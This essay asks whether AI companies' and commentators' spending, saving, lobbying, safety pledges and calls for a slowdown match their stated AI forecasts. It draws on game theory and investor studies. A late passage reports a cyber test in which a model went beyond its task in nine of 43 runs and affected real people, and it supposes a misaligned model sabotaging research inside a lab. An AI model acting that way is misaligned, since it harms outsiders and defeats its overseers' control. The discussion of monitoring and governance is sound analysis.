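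Anthropic's purchases are better evidence of its beliefs than its decisions not to buy. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"*, the company was reportedly planning at least ten gigawatts of compute over the next few years. Its revenue was then running at $14 billion a year. Amodei estimated that a gigawatt costs $10–15 billion a year, so ten would cost $100–150 billion a year, roughly seven to eleven times that revenue. A company that expected its sales to level off wouldn't plan this. But a company that thought AGI was decades away could, if it expected ordinary business software to keep selling as well as it had.

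Patel also made this point, saying that Amodei's outlook seemed compatible with believing that trillions of dollars in value were ten years away. Amodei disagreed and made a prediction that would distinguish the two views, saying he found it hard to see how the industry could fail to make trillions in revenue before 2030. In the slowest case he considered plausible, the country of geniuses arrives in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and takes two years to raise it to the trillions. He also estimated that the industry would have about 300 gigawatts in 2029, which at his prices would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. The industry as a whole would therefore be building for the future he describes, while each company limits its own spending to an amount it could survive if that forecast were wrong.

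### Meta's opposite argument

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, uses the same kind of reasoning to justify spending more. He said in an interview that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate" but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (quoted in Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'*). If a company builds expecting superintelligence in five years and it turns out to be possible in three, he said, the company would be out of position on what he thought would be the most important technology in history.

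Amodei's mistake would end his company, whereas Zuckerberg's would be very unfortunate. Zuckerberg didn't put a figure on being late, but suppose it would cost Meta $800 billion, four times the $200 billion it might waste. Building for the earlier date is then worthwhile if the chance that superintelligence will be possible in three years is above 20%. With the ratios assumed here, Meta would build and Anthropic would hold back if each gave the event it is betting on any probability between 20% and 80%. Their spending therefore gives an observer no good reason to conclude that Zuckerberg expected superintelligence sooner than Amodei did.

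Zuckerberg's "three years" was a hypothetical, so the record shouldn't list it as his forecast. He also didn't claim to be sure that the spending would pay off. In *Zuckerberg*, an article about the same interview, Molla quotes him as calling it "quite possible" that AI was a bubble. That doesn't contradict his spending, because a bet that needs only a 20% chance of success to be worth making can be worth making even if it will probably lose.

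His largest number is the least informative. At a White House dinner in September 2025, he said that Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. He then told President Trump on a live microphone, "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with." Smith reports that Meta's finance chief later said the figure covered all the company's planned American spending, including ordinary business operations. A pledge like this is close to cheap talk, meaning a statement that has no consequences for the speaker if it is false.

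Money a company has budgeted is better evidence. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reported that Meta expected to spend up to $135 billion on capital projects in 2026, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Amazon $200 billion. Anthropic had announced $50 billion for American data centres, without giving a yearly figure. But Meta, Alphabet and Amazon all have other uses for data centres, and the more useful a data centre would be without superintelligence, the less building it shows about when the company expects superintelligence.

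The terms of a company's contracts could reveal more about its beliefs than its total spending does. A company that pays extra for the right to cancel an order in 2028 probably has doubts about demand that year. A fixed ten-year lease on equipment useful only for running very advanced AI is hard to explain unless the company expects to have such AI. Companies seldom publish these terms, which can also reflect a lender's beliefs instead of the borrower's.

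### Retirement saving

Critics apply the same reasoning to individuals. Saving for retirement looks like a good test because its benefit comes decades later. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. In October 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported that he had said on a podcast that he doesn't save for retirement. Asked whether there was more than a 50% chance that humanity would be gone in ten years, he said that was how it looked to him.

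The headline's detail about the 401(k) adds little. A 401(k) is an American retirement account that workers pay into from their wages at a particular employer, and Soares left Google in 2014, so he couldn't have kept paying into his account there. His statement that he doesn't save for retirement at all is better evidence. He stopped saving long before he made this forecast, but the two are consistent, because someone in 2016 could have expected the world to last another decade and still doubted that it would last until they retired.

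In *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, Denkenberger (2025) proposed that people with short timelines estimate the chance that transformative AI will *not* have arrived by the time they retire, and save that percentage of what they would otherwise have saved. This rule gives savings rates close to the optimum in a textbook model. For a person with logarithmic utility who would normally save 10% of their income, the best rate in the model falls to about 5.3% if they give themselves a 50% chance of needing the money, and to about 2.2% if they give themselves a 20% chance.

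By this rule, a 50% chance of doom within ten years doesn't by itself justify saving nothing. But Soares's figure was "more than 50%", it covered only the next decade, and he may expect money to be of little use in many futures where people survive. If he thinks he has a 5% chance of reaching an ordinary retirement, then under the model he should save about half of one percent of his income, an amount few people would bother to open an account for. He may also prefer to spend the money now trying to prevent the disaster, since he said he does everything he can to stop it and doesn't think it is inevitable.

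Elon Musk recommends the same behaviour for the opposite reason. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk thinks AI will create such abundance that retirement savings "won't matter". *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (Schrager, 2026) gives his timescale as a decade or two and replies that AI can't suspend the basic laws of economics, although Schrager is optimistic about AI herself. Musk's advice reveals less about his beliefs than Soares's conduct reveals about Soares's, because Musk is so rich that he won't be short of money in old age if he is wrong.

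Other people with short timelines save more. In November 2026, Annapurna (2026) asked readers of the forum LessWrong, many of whom expect superintelligence soon, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* Only two had replied when the thread was a few hours old, and neither had stopped. One was trying to be more careful with money to get through the strange period ahead, and argued that even someone with an 80% chance of being dead in two years needs a plan for the other 20%. The other pointed out that if AI threatens to create a permanent underclass, people who see this coming have a reason to avoid falling into it, not to save less.

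| What a person expects AI to do before they retire | Effect on how much they should save |
|---|---|
| Kill everyone | Less |
| Make everybody rich | Less |
| Make workers poor and owners of capital rich | More |
| Arrive later, or change little | None |

The first three rows all describe people with short timelines, so you can't infer a person's timeline from their savings without knowing how they expect AI to turn out. A large pension is especially weak evidence against a short timeline. Retirement savings matter only in futures where the saver reaches old age and still needs money, and a sensible person plans for those futures even if they are unlikely. Tax rules weaken the evidence further, because Americans can withdraw what they have paid into a Roth IRA, another kind of retirement account, at any time without tax or penalty. Even someone who expects the world to end in 2030 therefore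 has little reason to avoid one.

A choice is stronger evidence of a belief when it would be expensive for someone who didn't hold that belief. Economists call such a choice a costly signal, and one example is an AI researcher's resignation that forfeits equity. *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes an example from the Cold War. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, joined the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, when American officials believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in nuclear missiles. He and his colleague Alain Enthoven, both in their late twenties, didn't join RAND's "extremely generous retirement plan", because neither thought he would live to collect.

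By Ellsberg's account, they gave up real money with no audience to impress, so they almost certainly believed their forecast. But they were wrong, since the supposed Soviet lead didn't exist and Ellsberg lived to 92. Giving up a pension can show that someone is sincere without showing that their forecast is accurate.

### How closely ordinary investors follow their own forecasts

A mismatch between someone's forecast and their behaviour is suspicious only if the two normally match. *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2021) tested this on people with large sums at stake. Every two months from February 2017 to June 2020, the investment company Vanguard asked a sample of its American clients what return they expected from the stock market over the next year. The study matched the 46,419 responses to anonymised records of what the same people owned. The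 average respondent was about 60 and had $520,000 at Vanguard.

People who expected higher returns did hold more shares, but only slightly more. For each additional percentage point of expected return, the proportion of a client's portfolio in shares rose by about 0.7 percentage points. In the standard model of an investor who can trade freely, which the economist Robert Merton published in 1969, it should rise by

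1 / (γ × variance of returns)

where γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. With γ at 4, a realistic value, and the historical standard deviation of returns at 20% a year, this comes to 6.25 percentage points. So a client who expected the market to return 10% held about 3.5 percentage points more in shares than one who expected 5%, when the model says the difference should be about 31.

Extreme risk aversion could explain the gap, but γ, which measures it, would have to be 36, and experiments usually find values between 3 and 10. Investors who disliked risk that much would also own hardly any shares, but these clients had about two thirds of their money in shares.

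Part of the gap comes from imprecise answers. The survey asked for expected returns both as a single number and as probabilities for different ranges, and the two answers had a correlation of only 0.49. When Giglio and colleagues used each answer to correct for errors in the other, the figure rose from 0.7 to about 1.2, which is still less than a fifth of what the model predicts.

Ordinary obstacles explain much of the rest. The link was weaker in accounts where selling shares could trigger a tax bill. It was less than half as strong among clients who rarely traded as among those who traded most, and weaker among people who seldom logged in or had little confidence in their own forecast. Many workplace pensions put employees into a default investment, and an earlier study of Vanguard clients found that 89% of people enrolled this way still had all their money in it a year later. Among clients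 who traded often, logged in at least seven times a month and were extremely confident, the strength of the link was about 3.6. That estimate is imprecise because few people meet all three conditions, but it is more than half of the model's prediction.

Most people with short timelines probably resemble the typical client more than the attentive trader. If the Vanguard ratio carried over to retirement saving, which nobody has tested, someone who should cut their saving from 10% of income to 5% would cut it only to about 9%. A critic would see little change and might accuse them of not believing what they say. Among the Vanguard clients, a one-standard-deviation increase in expected return went with an increase of only 0.16 standard deviations in the share of their portfolio in stocks. A link that weak is easy to detect across tens of thousands of responses but almost useless for working out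 what one person believes.

Large companies should behave more like the attentive trader, because they employ people to make forecasts and plan budgets, and they revisit their spending many times a year. But Amodei told Patel he had the impression that some of his competitors had never "written down the spreadsheet" and were "just doing stuff because it sounds cool". Amodei is not an impartial judge of his competitors, but if he is right, those companies' spending isn't based on a forecast, and it would be a mistake to infer one from it.

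Comparing an actor with its own past avoids part of the problem, because a person's or company's values usually change more slowly than its forecasts. Giglio and colleagues found that the link between beliefs and portfolios also held for the same client over time. Changes in a client's beliefs didn't predict when the client would trade, but they helped predict whether a client who did trade would buy or sell shares, and how much. So it is unfair to call someone insincere for not acting within weeks of announcing a shorter timeline, but reasonable to look at the next big decision they had to make anyway, such as a new lease or round of borrowing. If Anthropic signs contracts that would bankrupt it if revenue arrived a year late, then either it has become more confident or the balance between its gains and losses has changed, and Amodei should be able to say which.

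## Calling for a slowdown while continuing to race

Within nine hours of Amodei publishing *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, the heads of three rival labs had endorsed it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the lab SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. All four companies kept building more powerful models. Nearly ten weeks later, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in what *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls the largest initial public offering (IPO) ever.

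Asking for a slowdown while racing looks like a plain contradiction between recommendation and conduct. AI companies have a standard defence, which Amodei has set out at length. It rests on four premises:

1. Others will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. A careful developer at the front lowers the risk.
3. Our taking part doesn't speed the others up much.
4. We would slow down if the others did.

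### The evidence for the premises

There is good evidence that others would carry on if one company stopped. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic stopped, a rival would probably reach the same point within months. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. But this shows only that one company can't prevent powerful AI by stopping, and it might still delay it by those few months. The premise that others would carry on is also partly circular, because each company is one of the "others" in its rivals' argument.

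The September endorsements made it harder for Amodei to argue that his American rivals would race on without him. If he believes that Altman, Musk and Hassabis want to slow down, he has less reason to expect that. If he doesn't believe them, he is dismissing as empty the kind of statement he makes himself. He can still make the argument about China, where, as Berkowitz noted, nobody was having the same second thoughts.

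Amodei's evidence that a careful leader makes other companies more careful comes from recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Outsiders can't check this, but they can check what happened to Anthropic's safety policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research institute GovAI, credits company frameworks of this kind with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic doesn't have to be first to have this influence, and Amodei concedes in a footnote that the effect still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. His premise is therefore a better reason to stay near the front than to pull ahead.

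The premise about speeding up the others is the weakest. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but doesn't say by how much. Mowshowitz objects that a company at the front of a race to superintelligence can't run a race to the top on safety without drawing others into both races. By Amodei's own reasoning, accelerating the field matters more now than it did in 2023. He thinks a slowdown then would have achieved little, which implies that speeding up the field by a year did little harm. But he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If Anthropic's presence now brings dangerous AI forward by a year, it removes some or all of the extra time he is asking for.

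Until a company's competitors slow down, nobody can observe whether it would slow down with them. But some of its earlier actions give some evidence, and two small tables show which ones.

### Two companies that sound the same

Suppose a company has one rival, and each can slow down or race. The numbers are the company's own ratings of how good each outcome is.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
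| **Company slows** | 4 | 1 |
| **Company races** | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. The company does better by slowing down if its rival slows down too (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), but by racing if the rival races (2 rather than 1). So the company can sincerely want an agreement and still race without one, and its conduct doesn't contradict its recommendation.

The company's best choice depends on the chance, *q*, that its rival will slow down. Slowing is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*, so slowing is better when *q* is above 50%. Extra rivals make this threshold much harder to reach. If the company needs three rivals to slow down and gives each an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all three do is 51%. With four rivals, the chance falls to 41%, so the company races even though it thinks each one will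 probably slow down.

Now change one number, so that racing while the rival slows down is the best outcome of all.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 4 | 1 |
| **Company races** | 5 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The company does better by racing whatever the rival does, but it still prefers mutual slowing (4) to mutual racing (2). It too can therefore sincerely call for an agreement, even though it will have a reason to cheat once the agreement is in place.

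Until there is an agreement, companies in both of these positions will call for a slowdown while continuing to race. A challenge from David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, therefore wouldn't do much to show which position a company is in. On the night of 12 September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". But a company in a stag hunt would also decline unless it thought its rivals were likely to follow.

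A company's response to monitoring reveals more about its intentions. A company in a stag hunt doesn't intend to cheat, so it gives up little by letting outsiders watch, and it gains if its rivals are waiting for reassurance. A company in a prisoner's dilemma gives up its chance of the highest payoff, the 5 it would get by cheating while its rivals cooperate. The test is therefore whether the actor accepts monitoring of itself and rules that would penalize it for breaking them.

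A company may fail the test by refusing monitors only because it fears for its trade secrets. A company in a prisoner's dilemma may welcome strict enforcement because that is the only way for it to get from a payoff of 2 to 4. Passing therefore doesn't prove that a company would keep a promise if nobody were checking, but it does show that the company wants an agreement that works. An actor should fail if it calls for a slowdown only for the publicity, or if its proposed rules would burden its rivals heavily but not itself.

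### Embedded evaluators and the September replies

Anthropic passes the first part of the test. In September it committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei says it had begun working with them by November. He also wants a law requiring every frontier company to admit them.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks the evaluators won't restrain Anthropic. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose ruinous fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that evaluators paid a fifth of that will sooner or later apply to the company they are watching, while evaluators paid the same would depend on the same funders.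 He expects Anthropic and its evaluators to have a relationship like that of Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR, the group Amodei names as a possible evaluator, has over it.

How much this matters depends on which table is right. In a stag hunt, evaluators without any power to punish can be enough, since companies only need to see that the others are slowing down. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company gains 1 by cheating, so deterring it requires the chance of getting caught times the penalty to exceed 1. If evaluators catch 80% of violations, the penalty must be more than 1.25, and if there is no penalty, better evaluators make no difference. Karpf in effect assumes a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei's law would meet his objection if it imposed serious fines and stopped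 companies from dismissing their evaluators, but the voluntary scheme does neither.

The three rivals who replied in September differed in how much they offered. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt them too. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Berkowitz reports that Altman also ruled out an IPO in 2026, because OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Putting off an IPO can be a costly signal, but it is a weaker one if the company might have struggled to sell its shares at a good price. OpenAI may have been in that position, since Karpf describes Anthropic as beating it at its own game.

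Musk's reply was more surprising because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, but it didn't commit SpaceXAI to anything. Hassabis also promised nothing specific, and the details he said still needed working through are the ones that determine whether a rule is binding. Of the three replies, only Altman's contained anything outsiders could check.

Later that month six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei says it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. But companies can later ignore a voluntary accord, so signing one is much weaker evidence of commitment than supporting a law with the same contents.

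Karpf writes that Anthropic's Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Someone making the racer's defence can reply that a company needs money to stay near the front. But an IPO can also make racing alone more rewarding, because it increases the number of people whose wealth depends on Anthropic staying ahead of its rivals. This could move the company from a stag hunt, in which it does best to slow down if its rivals do, to a prisoner's dilemma, in which it does best to race whatever they do. Binding rules are therefore more necessary after the IPO, and Anthropic's support for them is stronger evidence if it continues after the IPO.

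### The November statement and the lobbying record

The day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which more than 1,000 people have since signed. The signatories say that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and that it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They accuse Anthropic's rivals of racing too, but single out Anthropic for using a reputation for safety to its advantage. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that CAIS also accuses the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

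A company that weakens a safety bill wants less regulation of itself, while one that seeks self-serving regulation may ask for a strict law that hurts its rivals more. A company can do both on different bills, but a critic needs different evidence for each accusation, and the statement doesn't name any bills.

Lobbying records are a promising source because a company lobbies to get results, not to impress the public. They are easy to misread, though, because the reports that companies file with Congress list the bills they lobbied on and the amount they spent, but not which side they took. To learn that, a critic has to find the letters a company sent to legislators and the amendments it asked for.

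In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to California legislators about SB 1047, an AI safety bill that was later vetoed. It asked them to narrow the bill, including by limiting the state's power to act against a company before any harm had occurred. After the legislature amended the bill, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Elon Musk supported it.

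Anthropic's request does count as weakening a bill, and it would have weakened a part that matters to anyone who fears an irreversible catastrophe. Such a person should want the state to step in beforehand, because a lawsuit afterwards would come too late. The defence is the one Amodei gives for all his early advice, that rules written before the risks were clear would have missed them. He now wants the government to be able to block both the release of a dangerous model and its use inside the company. This would let the government act before harm occurs, so his present position is much easier to reconcile with his forecast than Anthropic's was in July 2024.

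Amodei's position on state laws has also moved against Anthropic's apparent interest. In February 2026 he wanted a single federal standard that states could not depart from. By November, as Mowshowitz quotes him, he wanted any federal law to be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He added that companies that obey the law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Both policies would expose Anthropic to more regulation and more lawsuits. They are hard to reconcile with Karpf's claim that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, though Karpf was writing about the September essay.

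Other parts of Amodei's programme fit Karpf's description better. A law that makes every company adopt testing Anthropic already does would require little new from Anthropic. Amodei also backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which are meant to restrain China. They might be good policy, but supporting them isn't evidence that a company accepts limits on itself. A better test will come when Congress drafts a speed limit on self-improvement. If Anthropic's lobbyists ask for the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed, and for an agency to have the power to extend the wait, the company will have acted on his essay. CAIS will have its evidence if they instead ask for exemptions that cover Anthropic's main uses of its models.

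Constantin also reports the charge that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as one of its core advantages. These positions can be consistent, since a company may profit from something and still think the law should limit it. But if the company lists self-improvement as an advantage in a prospectus, it should also warn investors there that its chief executive is campaigning for a law to slow self-improvement down.

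The number of signatures adds less than it seems to, because the signatories want incompatible things. They include Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They can agree that Anthropic is hypocritical while disagreeing about whether it should stop racing or stop warning. In a comment that Constantin reports, Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said they all fear a company that has persuaded itself that the world is better off if it dominates, which might be a reason they share. This fear bears on the premise about a careful leader, since the company in the lead has the most reason to believe that premise.

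### Whether favouring a rule means following it alone

In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the philosopher G. A. Cohen asked how people can believe in an equal society and still keep far more than an equal share. Such people often vote for higher taxes without giving away what the taxes would take. They might say that one person's gift is too small to matter, or that giving when others don't would leave them worse off than their friends, whereas a tax would take money from their friends too.

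Saying that a gift is too small to matter is a poor excuse for not giving, because even a small gift helps whoever receives it. A company that declines to slow down alone has a better excuse if it really is in a stag hunt. By its own account, slowing alone would make things worse, taking the outcome from 2 to 1. Favouring a common rule doesn't oblige anyone to follow it alone when doing so would defeat the rule's purpose.

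The excuse doesn't cover measures in a rule that work even if only one company adopts them. Embedded evaluators at Anthropic can catch a dangerous practice there whether or not Google DeepMind has evaluators too. Better protection against theft and honest reports about risk are also useful when one company adopts them alone. A company that wants a rule requiring these measures but doesn't adopt them has to cite the cost to itself, as the rich egalitarian does when comparing themselves with their friends. Cost can be a fair excuse up to a point, but it weakens as the company gets richer.

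Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. To answer Cohen's question, Anthropic would have to explain why it can tolerate a 14-day wait but not a 30-day one, though the question doesn't determine what fraction Anthropic should adopt voluntarily.

If a rich egalitarian says they need their fortune to campaign for equality, it is natural to ask how much of it they spend on the campaign. Amodei's race to the top raises a similar question, because it treats Anthropic's lead as a means of making the industry safer, and the lead doesn't serve that purpose if the company never gives any of it up. He says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the record is mixed. In his view, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the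 near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by pressures that outsiders can't easily see.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Companies can also promise in advance to slow down or stop if some condition is met. Such a promise ties a forecast directly to conduct, so it is unusually useful to a critic. It is also easy to make while the condition looks unlikely. If a company thinks there is a 5% chance that it will ever have to keep the promise, its expected loss is a twentieth of what it would lose by keeping it.

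In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would vary from case to case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Several forecasts are now at or past that figure. In February 2026, Amodei gave even odds of a "country of geniuses" within two years, or perhaps three. Two years matches the figure exactly, while three implies about a 37% chance within two years if the yearly chance is constant. The AI Futures Project's November forecast gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, which at a constant rate implies a 53–84% chance within two years. These forecasts are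 for whichever company gets there first, and their milestones only roughly match the charter's AGI, which has to outperform people at most economically valuable work, but OpenAI could no longer dismiss the trigger as remote.

OpenAI itself judges whether the clause's other conditions are met, so it can deny that any rival is careful enough to deserve its help, or that any rival is ahead. When the leading companies are only a few months apart, each can sincerely think that it will be first, or at least level, and then nobody has to stop. The clause would work best if one careful project had a long lead, but it may never apply in a close race, which is what OpenAI was worried about.

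*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new list of principles for OpenAI published in April 2026, raised the question of whether the promise still stands. It doesn't mention the charter or claim to replace it, and it has no clause about ceasing to compete. In the closest passage, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". That suggests a joint pause, but the passage includes no trigger for one and no duty to help a rival finish first.

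OpenAI still had the charter on its website in August 2026, and in the April document Altman promised that the company would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". OpenAI's own pages therefore don't show that it has withdrawn the charter's promise, and a critic can fairly hold the company to it. But relying on that promise would be unwise, because OpenAI left its most demanding commitment out of a new statement of what guides its work. OpenAI could clear this up by saying whether the clause is in force and, if so, which rivals it considers careful enough.

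### Anthropic's dropped pause commitment

Anthropic's promise was easier to check, and Anthropic withdrew it openly. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Under that policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which says the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

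On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0, for reasons that were about other people's behaviour. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic added that the industry hadn't reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* repeats a comment in which the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

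In the stag hunt, the old pledge committed Anthropic to slow down even if everyone else raced, and so to accept the payoff of 1. Dropping the pledge made Anthropic's policy fit the racer's defence better. An observer who only wanted Anthropic's forecast, advice and conduct to be consistent with one another should count the change as an improvement.

The change casts doubt on Anthropic's other promises. A *unilateral* commitment to pause matters only when competitors are going ahead, yet Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for dropping the commitment. It had competitors in 2023 as well. The most charitable reading is that Anthropic hoped its example would bring rivals and regulators along, and found after more than two years that not enough had followed. Companies and legislators copied its policy's documentation more readily than its willingness to pause. That is a coherent reason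 for changing course, but it also counts against the premise that a careful leader makes others careful.

The retreat may also set an example. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. He asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. A company can also easily rewrite a voluntary policy, and Anthropic issued three further versions of its policy by the end of May.

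Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and for outside experts to review them. It also separates what Anthropic will do itself from what the company recommends to the whole industry, making it clearer which recommendations are conditional. Outsiders can read and criticise a risk report, but the report doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to stop.

Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, and in November he promised that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This new trigger depends on what Anthropic believes, whereas the old one depended on whether particular safeguards were ready when a model reached a particular level, which outsiders could at least partly investigate. A company could continue building AI until the day of a catastrophe without breaking the new promise. To make the promise checkable, Amodei would have to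 name findings that would change his mind, such as a specified kind of deception that persists after a year of attempts to remove it.

### Pausing first

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project don't think slowing down has to wait for an agreement. Lifland favors pausing before negotiating partly because it would "signal seriousness to China". A pause could persuade the other side when speeches can't, because a government that only pretended to want a deal would lose by pausing.

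The stag hunt gives a rough idea of when this pays. Suppose a pause takes up a fraction *f* of the period that matters. During the pause the outcome is 1. Afterwards it is 4 if the pause has brought the rival into an agreement, which happens with probability *x*, and otherwise both sides return to racing, at 2. If there would be no agreement without the pause, pausing first is better when

*x* > *f* / (2(1 − *f*))

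A pause that lasts a tenth of the period is worthwhile if it has about a 6% chance of getting the rival to join. A pause that lasts a quarter of the period needs a 17% chance, and one that lasts half needs a 50% chance. A short pause that a country can end at will may therefore be worth trying even if the rival probably won't join.

These figures assume that a country can resume the race where it left off. If it permanently loses part of its lead by pausing, so that later racing is worth 1.5 instead of 2, the required chance for the shortest pause rises from 6% to 24%. The Chinese government might also see a pause as weakness, or as a gift. The disagreement is then about how likely China is to respond and how much of its lead a country keeps after a pause. Someone can reject pausing first on those grounds and still sincerely want an agreement.

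Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. He puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A three-month national pause would use up between a quarter and half of a lead that long, which is within his limit, so he needs some other reason to oppose it. He also calls a pause infeasible, and some evidence supports him. A national pause would need White House backing, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms the White House gave AI companies in September as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

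## Dismissing near-term danger while building larger models

Some actors say that dangerous misalignment is remote while spending heavily on making AI more capable. This is consistent if their reason for not worrying still holds for the AI they plan to build, but not if they feel safe because AI lacks an ability that their own plans depend on it gaining.

### Slow adoption and resilience

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the fullest case for calm in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that even a transformative technology takes a long time to change the world. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* separate inventing a method, such as the large language model, from building products that use it, such as an AI code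 editor, and from the gradual spread of those products as people change how they work. A jump in what models can do directly speeds up only the first of these.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and to rely on resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI would be hard to control, because these would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The argument holds only if adoption stays slow enough for institutions to respond and people can keep control of advanced AI with ordinary engineering and oversight.

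The strongest objection is that AI companies can adopt their own models quickly. A developer can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for customers or regulators. The acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic happened inside such a company. If a misaligned model sabotaged research there, the slow spread of AI through hospitals and law firms would be no protection. The case for dismissing near-term danger then depends entirely on the second assumption.

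Recent evidence on that assumption can be read both ways. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was an ordinary accident with an ordinary fix, since the institute had deliberately left internet access on, with Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off, and has since stopped enabling access by default. But the institute made that change after the failure, and correcting problems this way works only as long as the failures are small enough to recover from.

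Someone can also support similar policies while rejecting the thesis. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that the pair are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It also accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, but argues that this would be because AI isn't normal, which makes it more important not to slow down work on defences. Support for resilience therefore doesn't show which view of AI someone holds. The thesis also doesn't justify opposing every AI law. A review on the legal site Jotwell points out that the argument doesn't extend to laws about present harms, such as deepfakes.

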